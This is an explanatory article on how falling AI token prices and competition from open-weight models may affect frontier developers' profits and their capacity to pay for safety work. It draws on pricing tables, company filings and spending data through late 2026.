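# Price competition from cheap and open-weight AI models, and whether it shrinks the profits that pay for safety

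## Why might cheap AI models leave less money for safety?

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly sell access to their models, and the price of that access has fallen steeply since 2023. Frontier developers, whose best models are at or near the highest capability available, now compete with rivals that charge far less. Some of these rivals are low-cost entrants, developers that compete mainly on price. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run. Inference hosts, companies that run these models on their own machines and sell access to them, can then undercut frontier developers without having paid for any training.

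Customers gain from price competition, but some people who study the dangers of AI worry that it reduces the profits that let frontier developers afford safety measures. These developers pay for safety work, which includes research on making models safe, testing before release, and safeguards that run while a model is in use. They also sometimes practise withholding, which means delaying, restricting or not releasing a model or feature because of its risks, and this costs money too. Other people think smaller profits would slow a dangerous race, or that the leading developers have not lost any profits.

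### How a frontier developer earns and spends

Most of the income comes from businesses and individuals. Businesses connect their software to a model through an API (application programming interface) and pay by the token, a unit of text a few characters long. The published rate, or list price, is usually quoted per million tokens, and big customers can negotiate a lower rate. Individuals more often pay a flat monthly subscription.

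Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed its finances in October 2026 when it filed to sell shares to the public. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from enterprise customers who pay for what they use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn and Herrera, 2026). The company sells no advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so it has no second business to make up for lost revenue if token prices collapse. Many of its customers can also cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A cheaper rival could therefore take business away quickly, and Anthropic warns investors that it may have to lower its token prices.

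The cost of serving customers, meaning the computing needed to answer their requests, grows with sales. Training a model costs a great deal before the first customer arrives, and that cost stays the same however many tokens the company later sells. In the first half of 2026, Kahn reports, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. It also pays about 5,300 staff.

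One line of arithmetic holds all of this together:

profit = tokens sold × (price − serving cost) − training and research − safety work − other costs

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after serving cost and the other direct costs of sales. Operating margin is the share left after all running costs, including research and training, so a company can have a high gross margin and still lose money.

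A hypothetical example shows how sensitive profit is to price. A developer sells 100 million blocks of a million tokens each, charging $10 a block and spending $4 a block on serving, which leaves $600 million. Training and research take $350 million, safety work $50 million and other costs $100 million, so the profit is $100 million. If a rival then forces the price down to $8, the margin on each block falls by a third and the profit becomes a loss of $100 million. Eliminating safety work entirely would recover only a quarter of the $200 million fall in profit. But if serving cost drops to $2 a block in the same period, or if customers respond to the lower price by buying 50% more, profit returns to $100 million.

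Rent, in economics, is profit above what a company needs to stay in business, earned because rivals cannot match its product. Slack is the money, computing power or time a company can spend without endangering its survival or competitive position. For example, a developer six months ahead of its rivals has slack in time because it can test a model for another month and still be first.

### The alignment tax

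People in AI safety call the extra cost of a safe system the alignment tax, where "alignment" means the effort to make an AI system do what people intend. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a forum devoted partly to AI risk, cautions that the word "tax" can mislead, because the cost may be developers' time, extra computing or worse performance as well as money. The tax can range from nothing to the point where aligning a system makes it useless, which leaves a choice between an unsafe system and none. Christiano saw two ways to respond. Companies and governments can find the will to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it.

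Safety work can reduce a developer's profit in three ways. Research and testing are a direct cost. Delaying a release means months in which the developer sells no tokens from the new model. Safety measures that worsen the model's performance lower the price customers will pay.

The performance part of the tax is the easiest to measure. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, defines the tax as the drop in a model's score on reasoning tasks after safety training, so there is no tax if the score holds steady or rises. In experiments reported in an earlier paper, *Safety Tax* (2025), training models to reason made them less safe. Further safety training restored their safety but lowered their reasoning scores, and the more effective safety data lowered them more. The paper concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, at least when safety training comes as a separate stage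 after reasoning training.

That now looks too pessimistic. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several ways to shrink the safety tax, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while safety training adjusts the rest. But these experiments only measure how safety training affects test scores, not the cost of testing a model for two more months or not selling it at all.

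*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, gives the fullest early statement of the claim that competition makes the costs of responsible development hard to bear. It argues that a responsible company spends money on testing and research, gives up revenue from products it decides not to build, and may lose the advantage of being first. If being first is worth more than being second, a company can improve its expected position by cutting safety work to move faster. This worsens its competitors' positions and gives them reason to cut safety work too. Each company then ends up in roughly the position it would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. Economists call this a collective action problem, because every company would prefer that all of them were cautious, but any company that is cautious alone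 falls behind.

Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage to moving first, though they concede that latecomers often do better. They also argue that drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces have made safety failures expensive in older industries.

Their argument, however, is about speed and hardly touches price. Where they do mention price wars, they class them as a collective action problem with mostly good effects, because consumers pay less. The worry about cheap models depends on low prices leading to weak safety, which the 2019 paper does not argue. Later restatements tend to blur the difference between speed and price. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns in general terms that fierce competition may distort the costs and benefits of responsible development, and quotes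 OpenAI's charter on the danger of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". That quotation is about a lack of time, whereas a price war first reduces the money available.

### The argument in four links

Spelled out, the argument about cheap models runs:

1. Rivals that sell cheaply or give models away push down the prices that frontier developers can charge.
2. Lower prices shrink frontier developers' rents.
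3. Smaller rents leave them with less slack.
4. With less slack, they do less safety work or less withholding.

The conclusion needs all four, and each of them can fail.

Prices stay up if customers do not see the cheap model as a substitute. A bank that wants the most capable coding assistant may not care that a weaker one costs a tenth as much.

Rents can survive a fall in prices, as the example of the invented developer showed, if serving costs fall as fast or if customers buy enough extra tokens. A loss also doesn't prove that there is a price war. Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, which it attributed primarily to expensive short-term computing and a non-cash charge for matching donations (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

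Investors can supply slack even without rents. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, according to Rijo's account of the filing. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash. Anthropic's cash did not come from profits on sales to customers. It is unclear how much of it counts as slack, because the company has also signed purchase commitments and leases of roughly $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and owes much of that regardless of demand. Investors presumably expect rents later, so they could stop supplying money if cheap rivals convinced them those rents would not come.

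Finally, some safety work may not depend on spare profit, because it pays for itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells a language model to several competing firms. The provider's profit is its access fees minus serving costs and safety investment, which is close to the accounting line above. The firms suffer the damage when the language model makes errors, so a safer one is worth more to them and the provider can charge more for it. The provider collects only part of that extra value, so it may invest too little, but it has a reason to invest something even if its profits are small. The analysis covers lower-impact errors such as toxic output or bad advice, not catastrophic risks. That is a serious limitation here, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who are not customers, and nobody pays higher token prices to protect them.

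A company's legal duties and convictions may also protect its safety work when profits are low. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It is hard to know in advance how much this obligation would protect safety work under financial pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found that the company played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

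Lower profits also might not reduce safety spending if the company was never going to spend the extra money on safety. It may have planned to put those spare billions into a bigger training run.

### Means, something to lose, and a prize

In the four links, rents are a source of funds. The size of rents could affect safety in three ways, not all in the same direction.

A company that earns more than it needs can pay for safety researchers and longer testing, and can afford not to sell some products.

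The more profit a developer expects to earn by staying in business, the more it would lose in a disaster that ruined it, and the more reason it has to be careful.

The more profit the leading AI company can expect to earn, the more its rivals will risk to take the lead.

Cheap rivals that shrink rents are dangerous if rents matter mainly because they pay for safety or give companies something to lose. The same rivals do some good if rents matter mainly as a prize, since companies have less reason to cut corners for a smaller reward. Askell and colleagues touch on both cases. They observe that a company cannot pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost more. They also describe a race in which companies cut safety effort until winning is barely worth it.

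The profits that pay for safety work may be separate from the profits that motivate developers to race. A company pays its safety staff out of this year's income or cash that investors have already provided, but it may be racing for what the first developer of a far more powerful system could earn years from now. Cheap models could cut deeply into current profits while barely reducing that future prize. Frontier developers would then have less to spend on safety and about as much reason to hurry.

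## How far have prices for AI models fallen since 2023?

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 for every million tokens a customer sent to the model. In November 2026 it charged $8 for GPT-6.2 Astra, by then its best model, a fall of 73%. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell much further. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that beat GPT-4 on a test of PhD-level science questions, was available for about a three-hundredth of GPT-4's price.

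People who say that AI has become cheaper may be talking about any of four prices:

- the list price of the best model
- the price for a fixed capability, meaning the lowest price at which a customer can buy a given level of performance at a given date
- the average price customers pay per token
- the cost of a completed task

A frontier developer's income depends most directly on its list prices and on the average price its customers pay. The price for a fixed capability tracks how quickly last year's best model loses value. Sensible customers would compare the cost of a completed task if it were easy to measure.

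### The list price of the best model

Developers charge one price for input tokens (the text a customer sends) and a higher one for output tokens (the text the model writes), because writing takes more computation. Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, combines the two into a single average price, giving input three times the weight of output. The "blend" column below uses the same weighting. All prices are in dollars per million tokens.

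| Date | Model | Input | Output | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 30.00 | 60.00 | 37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 10.00 | 30.00 | 15.00 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5.00 | 15.00 | 7.50 |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, updated version | 2.50 | 10.00 | 4.38 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.55 | 2.19 | 0.96 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 10.00 | 40.00 | 17.50 |
| June 2025 | o3, after an 80% cut | 2.00 | 8.00 | 3.50 |
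| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.25 | 10.00 | 3.44 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 10.00 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5.00 | 30.00 | 11.25 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 20.00 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 | 16.00 |

The blended price of OpenAI's main model fell by 91% between GPT-4 and GPT-5, then more than tripled in eight months. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's review of three years of list prices, reported in May 2026 that flagship prices had dropped and then started to rise. A month later Anthropic launched Fable 5, a tier above its Opus models, at nearly six times the blended price of GPT-5 and more than half that of the original GPT-4.

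The trend depends on which model one counts as the best. In August 2025, Anthropic charged $15 for input and $75 for output on Claude Opus 4.1, a blended price of $30, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had a blended price of $3.44. The price of Anthropic's flagship fell by two-thirds that November, when Opus 4.5 replaced Opus 4.1. OpenAI's flagship, by contrast, has become more expensive.

The amount of text in a token also varies. Developers split text into tokens in different ways and sometimes change their method, so the same page can take more tokens on one model than on another. R1 and the models below it in the table can also "reason", meaning they write out long working before they answer, and customers pay for that working as output.

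List prices also come with discounts and surcharges. OpenAI halves the price of GPT-6.2 Astra for work that can wait in a batch and doubles it for a fast mode, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). If a request contains more than 272,000 input tokens, the customer pays double for input and 1.5 times as much for output.

Fable 5 can do a great deal that GPT-4 could not. If list prices stay level while models improve, prices have in one sense fallen, and measuring that fall means comparing the prices of models that perform equally well.

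### The price for a fixed capability

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how fast the price of a given level of performance falls. It started with a score that a leading model had reached on a benchmark (a standard test), such as GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It then went through later models in order of release and kept each one that matched or beat that score at a lower price than any earlier model that had done so. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time, and the slope gives the factor by which the price falls each year.

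The price of matching GPT-4 on the science questions fell 40-fold a year, based on a fitted line. The blended prices behind that estimate were $37.50 for GPT-4 in March 2023, $15 for GPT-4 Turbo in November, $6 for Mistral Large in February 2024, 50 cents for Claude 3 Haiku in March, 13 cents for Gemini 1.5 Flash in May and 12 cents for Phi 4 in December. Most of the fall came in the six months between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the price hardly moved for the rest of 2024. Comparing only GPT-4 with Phi 4 gives a fall of about 26-fold a year. The fitted line is steeper because it starts at $53, above GPT-4's real price, and ends at 8 cents, below Phi 4's.

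Epoch AI repeated the exercise on six benchmarks and at several levels of performance. Prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls all began after January 2024, and the median rose to 200-fold when the researchers dropped the earlier data. They doubted that such rates would last.

The top of that range deserves caution. One of the steepest trends, for GPT-4o's level on the science questions, is based on only four models released over seven months. Their prices fell from $7.50 to 12 cents, or about 62-fold. The figure of nearly 900 comes from extrapolating that seven-month trend to a full year.

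Epoch AI names other limits. Developers sometimes train on benchmark questions, deliberately or not, so a cheap model may match GPT-4 on the test but not in actual use. The study left out reasoning models because they write so many more tokens that comparing prices per token would be misleading. As a check, the researchers also measured the total cost of running the tests, which had fallen about as fast as the price per token. Where the two differed most, the cost of testing fell 200-fold a year and the price per token 400-fold.

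The size of the price drop also depends on the score used as the threshold. GPT-4's 33% was weak for a test where guessing gets 25%, so a small model could beat it fairly soon.

Other estimates are lower. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the price of using a model at GPT-3.5's level fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, more than 280-fold in total and roughly 20-fold a year. The same two prices appear in Epoch AI's data, so Stanford's figure is hardly independent. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that prices fell roughly tenfold a year.

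Epoch AI's price data ends in February 2025. More recent evidence is less complete, but it covers models at the frontier. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, the data scientist Woolf (2026) compiled a timeline of that summer's price changes and tried the models himself. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 at $10 for input and $50 for output. On September 29 it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found comparable to Astra, at $2 and $10. So, in one experienced user's judgement, the price of that level of performance fell fivefold in 26 days. It would be a mistake to annualise this rate, because it would compound to a fall by a factor of several billion in a year.

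A month is a short time for a frontier developer to earn back the cost of a model that nobody else can match. In this case, though, OpenAI undercut its own model, Astra.

### Why coding agents make cached input so important

The table above leaves out the most important price in the 2026 cuts, the price of cached input. A model has no memory of its own between requests, so each time a coding agent (a model that works on software step by step, reading files, editing them and running tests) takes a step, the software around it sends the whole conversation again. The model's developer can store the results of processing the old text, reuse them, and charge much less for that text. Developers call this text cached input and each reuse a cache read.

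Take an invented agent that needs 100 steps to fix a bug. At each step it receives 1,500 tokens of new text, such as the contents of a file, and writes 500 tokens. The conversation therefore grows by 2,000 tokens a step, and the amount of old text that the model re-reads is

2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99) = 9.9 million tokens

The agent has read only 150,000 tokens of new text and written 50,000. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens of new input, $50 per million of output and $1 per million of cached input. At those prices the job costs $9.90 for old text, $1.50 for new text and $2.50 for output, or $13.90 in total. Without the cached rate it would cost $103.

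On September 1, 2026, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. The prices for input and output stayed at $10 and $50, but the price of cached input fell from $1 to 25 cents. The same bug fix would now cost $6.48, which is 53% less.

Woolf estimates a larger saving. He puts cache reads at 96% to 99% of a coding agent's token expenditure and concludes that Fable 5.1 is 70% to 75% cheaper to use. He seems to confuse the share of tokens with the share of spending. In the example, old text makes up 98% of the tokens but 71% of the original bill, because old tokens are cheaper. The saving would be closer to his figure for an agent that wrote less and ran for longer. The example leaves out the fee that some developers charge for storing text in the cache.

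Businesses pay far less than list price. Ramp, an American company whose software tracks corporate spending, reported that its customers paid 62 cents per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, when the list price for input was $3. An article from Ramp in the Star-Telegram attributes the gap to caching. Work that reuses the same documents draws more than 80% of its input from the cache, compared with less than 20% for work that uses new documents each time.

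The effect is large enough that a model with a higher list price can cost businesses less per token. GPT-5.5 has a much higher list price than GPT-4o, yet Ramp found that businesses paid $1.42 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 and $2.31 for GPT-4o. The most likely reason is that they use GPT-5.5 for agents, which re-read a lot of text, and GPT-4o for short jobs.

### The price cuts of 2026

The next table gives the main price changes from June to November 2026, again in dollars per million tokens. The prices up to September come from Woolf's timeline, and the November price comes from TrustList's page. OpenAI's models, from most capable to smallest, are Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Anthropic's, in the same order, are Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.

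| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
| June 30 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, after cut | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol, after cut | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 |
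| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.40 |

Prices for the cheapest models fell sharply. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% on July 30 and then launched its successor at half the remaining price or less, so the input price of OpenAI's smallest model fell 90% in under three months. Anthropic followed in October with Haiku 5.5, cutting its price by 90% to match Luna, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*.

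Among mid-priced models, OpenAI cut Sol's input price by 60% and its output price by two thirds between June and late September. Anthropic had announced that Sonnet 5's input price would rise from $2 to $3 on September 1, but it cancelled the increase on August 10. The table doesn't show this as a cut because the price stayed at $2.

Some of the cuts were temporary. OpenAI offered the August price of GPT-5.6 Sol for only three months. PYMNTS reports that Google launched its mid-tier Gemini 3.6 Flash in July at $1.50 for input and halved that price within weeks, but the price is due to go back up on January 1, 2027.

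Prices fell least for the top models. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra all cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Stegmüller reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* that OpenAI charged less for GPT-6.2 Astra in November but left Sol's prices unchanged. Astra's headline prices fell by 20%, but its cached input price fell by 60%, and the hypothetical bug fix would cost 48% less than on GPT-6 Astra. Even so, OpenAI's best model now costs 80 times as much per input token as GPT-6 Luna. In June, the most expensive model in its GPT-5.6 range cost five times as much as the cheapest.

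OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been responding to each other, since GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 came out on the same day. Woolf interprets the whole sequence as tit for tat. He also sees pressure from cheaper rivals, because a programmer can switch models by changing one setting. But Anthropic attributed Opus 5.5's price to the model needing less computing to serve than Opus 5.

Price lists alone cannot show whether profit margins have shrunk, because a price cut that only passes on lower serving costs leaves the margin intact. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking margins had caused the earlier price falls, although it did not model the causes.

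### The average price customers pay

A company that sees many customers' bills can calculate the average price per token by dividing the money they spent by the tokens they used. This average includes discounts and cache reads, but it also changes when customers switch models, even if no developer has changed a price.

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to many different models. In May 2026 these customers used 20% more tokens than in April and spent 43% more, so the average price per token rose by almost 20%, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). In the same month DeepSeek's share rose from under 1% to 17% of the tokens, but only about 1% of the spending. The average price of tokens from other models must therefore have risen by about 40%, which suggests that customers were moving to more expensive models or using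 models in more expensive ways.

The average price per token was flat in June. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports a 13.6% fall in July, when spending grew by 37%. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports a further 23.2% fall in August, when open-weight models reached 56% of all tokens on the gateway. Multiplied together, the monthly changes since April leave the price at the end of August at about 78% of April's. Woolf cites a later Vercel figure of 43.3%. Unless Vercel revised its earlier numbers, the price must have fallen by more than 40% in September, when GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 came out.

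The shift towards open-weight models accounts for part of the fall since April. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that in June these models processed 29% of tokens but accounted for under 4% of spending. They therefore cost customers a tenth as much per token as other models, or less, so the average price drops when customers move work to them.

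Ramp's data covers a different group, American businesses that pay for AI through company cards and invoices. Few of them use open-weight models. Only 3.6% of all businesses on its platform used the services that Ramp treats as a sign of open-weight use, and even that is an overestimate because those services also sell closed models. Yet the average price for this group also fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in early September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

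Ramp separately reports an average of 72 cents for April 2026, one month after the $1.15 peak. Either the average fell by more than a third in a month or Ramp calculated the two figures differently. If 72 cents is the better starting point, the price had barely changed by September.

In *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026), Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, attributed the fall to price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic and to customers switching to cheaper models. Some businesses had made models such as Terra and Sonnet the default for their staff, and frontier models' share of tokens fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September.

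From the start of August to early September, OpenAI's average price fell 38% to 48 cents, and Anthropic's fell 22% to 90 cents. Kharazian took this as a sign that Anthropic could still charge more than OpenAI, though its advantage was shrinking. The gap may also be partly due to differences in what customers use each company's models for, and the averages don't separate this effect from pricing power.

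Total spending rose as the price per token fell. By spring 2026 the average monthly token spending of Ramp's customers had grown 13-fold since January 2025, according to Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026). Growth then slowed sharply. Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the average price fell by a further 21% in a month while AI spending in October rose by 1.65% to a new peak. If all that spending went on tokens, customers bought almost 30% more of them. Frontier models accounted for 69.5% of spending, slightly more than in September.

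### The cost of a completed task

Customers want a repaired program or a finished report, and a cheap token is a bad bargain if the model needs many more of them or keeps getting the work wrong. A simple formula allows for failure by multiplying the cost of one attempt by the expected number of attempts:

cost of a completed task = (tokens used in one attempt × their prices) × 1/p

Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, while an expensive one costs $6 and succeeds nine times in ten. On average, the cheap model costs $10 per completed task and the expensive one $6.67.

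The formula makes weak models look better than they are, because it assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. A success rate of one in ten may mean that the model always completes a tenth of the tasks and never completes the others, however many times it retries. Someone also has to notice the failures, and half an hour of a programmer's time costs more than any token bill in these examples.

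A developer can keep its prices the same and still lower the cost of a task by making a model that needs fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding work from fewer output tokens. If that holds for a customer's own work, Sol became cheaper to use in November even though its listed price didn't change.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026 that she wanted enterprise customers to pay only for completed work rather than by the token, Roytburg reports. Under such contracts OpenAI would bear the cost of failed attempts and keep the savings when its models needed fewer tokens to do a job. A rival with cheaper tokens would then have to show that it could finish the same job for less.

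## How does a model that anyone can download limit what others can charge?

An open-weight model can hold down a frontier developer's prices even if few customers use it, because every customer could switch to it at a known price. The frontier developer can charge more than that only if its own answers are worth more to customers. The open model limits prices most when hosts sell it for little more than it costs to run and customers find it nearly as good.

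### From free weights to a low price

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any number of inference hosts can sell access to it. They all offer the same product, so customers can switch to a host that charges less, which pushes the price towards the cost of serving the model. A closed model doesn't face this competition, because only its developer and the cloud companies it licenses can sell it.

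*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers and hosts. Sixteen hosts sold DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, and competed on price and speed. Five sellers offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. In summer 2025, customers paid an average of 23 cents per million input tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones.

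Nagle and Yue attribute most of that difference to competition among hosts. But they had no figures for what closed models cost to serve, and some of those models may be more expensive to run than open ones. Open models with more hosts did tend to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

Hosts don't always undercut one another. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best closed models at coding. Seven hosts soon offered it on OpenRouter, and most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). K3's licence requires some commercial users to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that in August Moonshot was also seeking up to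 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3. A host that gave Moonshot 30% of its revenue would have to charge at least $2.86 for every $2 it spent on serving the model to break even.

From September, the closed model GPT-6 Sol cost a third less than the open model K3 had in July. An open model that costs more than a good closed one puts little pressure on the closed model's price.

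### What a frontier developer can charge

A customer with a task to do can compare the two models by what is left after paying for each. The frontier model is the better buy if

value of its answer − its price ≥ value of the open model's answer − the open model's price

Rearranging this gives the highest price the frontier developer can charge:

frontier price ≤ open price + (value of frontier answer − value of open answer)

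Prices here are per task, not per token. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* mentions reports that Kimi uses so many more tokens than OpenAI's Sol that it loses its price advantage.

Two invented tasks show how much the cap can vary.

| Task | Value of frontier answer | Value of open answer | Open price | Highest frontier price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as summarising a meeting | $1.00 | $0.98 | $0.02 | $0.04 |
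| Hard, such as finding a flaw in a long contract | $10.00 | $4.00 | $0.10 | $6.10 |

The frontier model's summary is worth a dollar to the customer, but its developer can charge only four cents because the open model does almost as well for two cents. For the contract, the developer can charge 61 times the open model's price.

The developer's profit also depends on serving cost. If the frontier model costs 3 cents to run on the routine task, the developer earns at most a cent. If it costs 5 cents, the developer loses money at any price the customer would accept. On the hard task, the developer could earn up to $5.60 even with a serving cost of 50 cents. The developer can therefore still profit where the quality gap matters to the customer, but earns almost nothing on other tasks.

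The cap also changes as models improve. If a new open model does contract review worth $9 instead of $4, the most the frontier developer can charge drops from $6.10 to $1.10. A better frontier model raises the cap again. In *The moat is moot*, Nicolas (2026) uses this point to defend the leading companies. He accepts that any single model becomes a commodity whose price heads towards zero, but argues that a company can keep earning by staying ahead.

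A developer that sells one model at one price per token cannot charge less for summaries than for work on contracts. It can get around this by selling a range of models at different prices. The price cuts of 2026 fit that pattern, since they were much deeper for the smallest models than for the best ones, though lower serving costs could explain some of the difference.

The formula sets the same cap if the customer's best alternative is another closed model, even one from the same developer. Nolan reports that, in Ramp's data, Anthropic's Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. Ramp's economist concluded that Fable 5 had reached the most that businesses would pay. The other 94% of tokens came from Anthropic's cheaper models, so Opus or Sonnet, rather than Kimi, probably limited what many of these customers would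 pay for Fable.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its latest general estimate, from May 2026, was that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points.

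The change from three months to four is too small to call a trend, but it suggests that open models have stopped catching up. They had been gaining quickly before that. Nagle and Yue found that open models took 27 weeks to match the best closed score on a test of PhD-level science questions in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

Open-weight models lag further behind in some skills. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and it was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture. The cybersecurity lag also affects how long a dangerous capability stays out of general reach. Experts quoted in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* put Chinese models six to twelve months behind in general.

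These estimates measure the time since a closed model first reached the open model's current level, so they don't show how long open models will need to match today's best. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open model GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a combined index, had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60.

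Benchmarks could overstate or understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. The first model to pass a threshold has often had some luck on the test, and closed models get more chances to be lucky because testers usually run more of them. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) warns that this could exaggerate the lag. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. If so, a customer whose requests vary a lot would find open models further behind than the benchmarks suggest.

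The same lag in months can also have different effects on what frontier developers can charge. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. R1 was also only months behind the frontier, but models with that lag are now good enough for work that companies pay for. Once open and frontier models can both do a task well, the quality gap on that task closes permanently, and frontier developers have to find harder tasks to charge for.

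### Sending easy work to cheap models

Customers can compare prices task by task, sending each request to the cheapest model that will handle it well enough and keeping the expensive model for the rest. This is called routing. Some companies set rules by type of work, and others use software that judges each request.

AT&T's programmers still use the most advanced models to write code, but can use open ones for easier jobs such as summarising code that colleagues have submitted. *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reports that some advanced tasks became up to 56% cheaper while quality fell by 2%. Uber, which had used up its annual AI budget in three months, cut its cost per AI session by 52% by using open models, caching and lower effort settings.

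In Uber's tests of code review, a review cost 30 cents with the most expensive open model, 50 cents with the cheapest frontier model and $2.50 with the most expensive one. By the formula, the $2.50 review is worth buying if it is worth at least $2.20 more than the open model's. If an engineer costs $120 an hour, or $2 a minute, the $2.50 review has to save a little over a minute more of the engineer's time. Frontier developers can therefore charge many times the open model's price for work like this if their model saves that much time.

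Before companies adopted routing, they paid frontier prices for some work that a cheap model could have done. Routing removes that overpayment, which was rent for the frontier developer, even when the developer keeps all the hard tasks.

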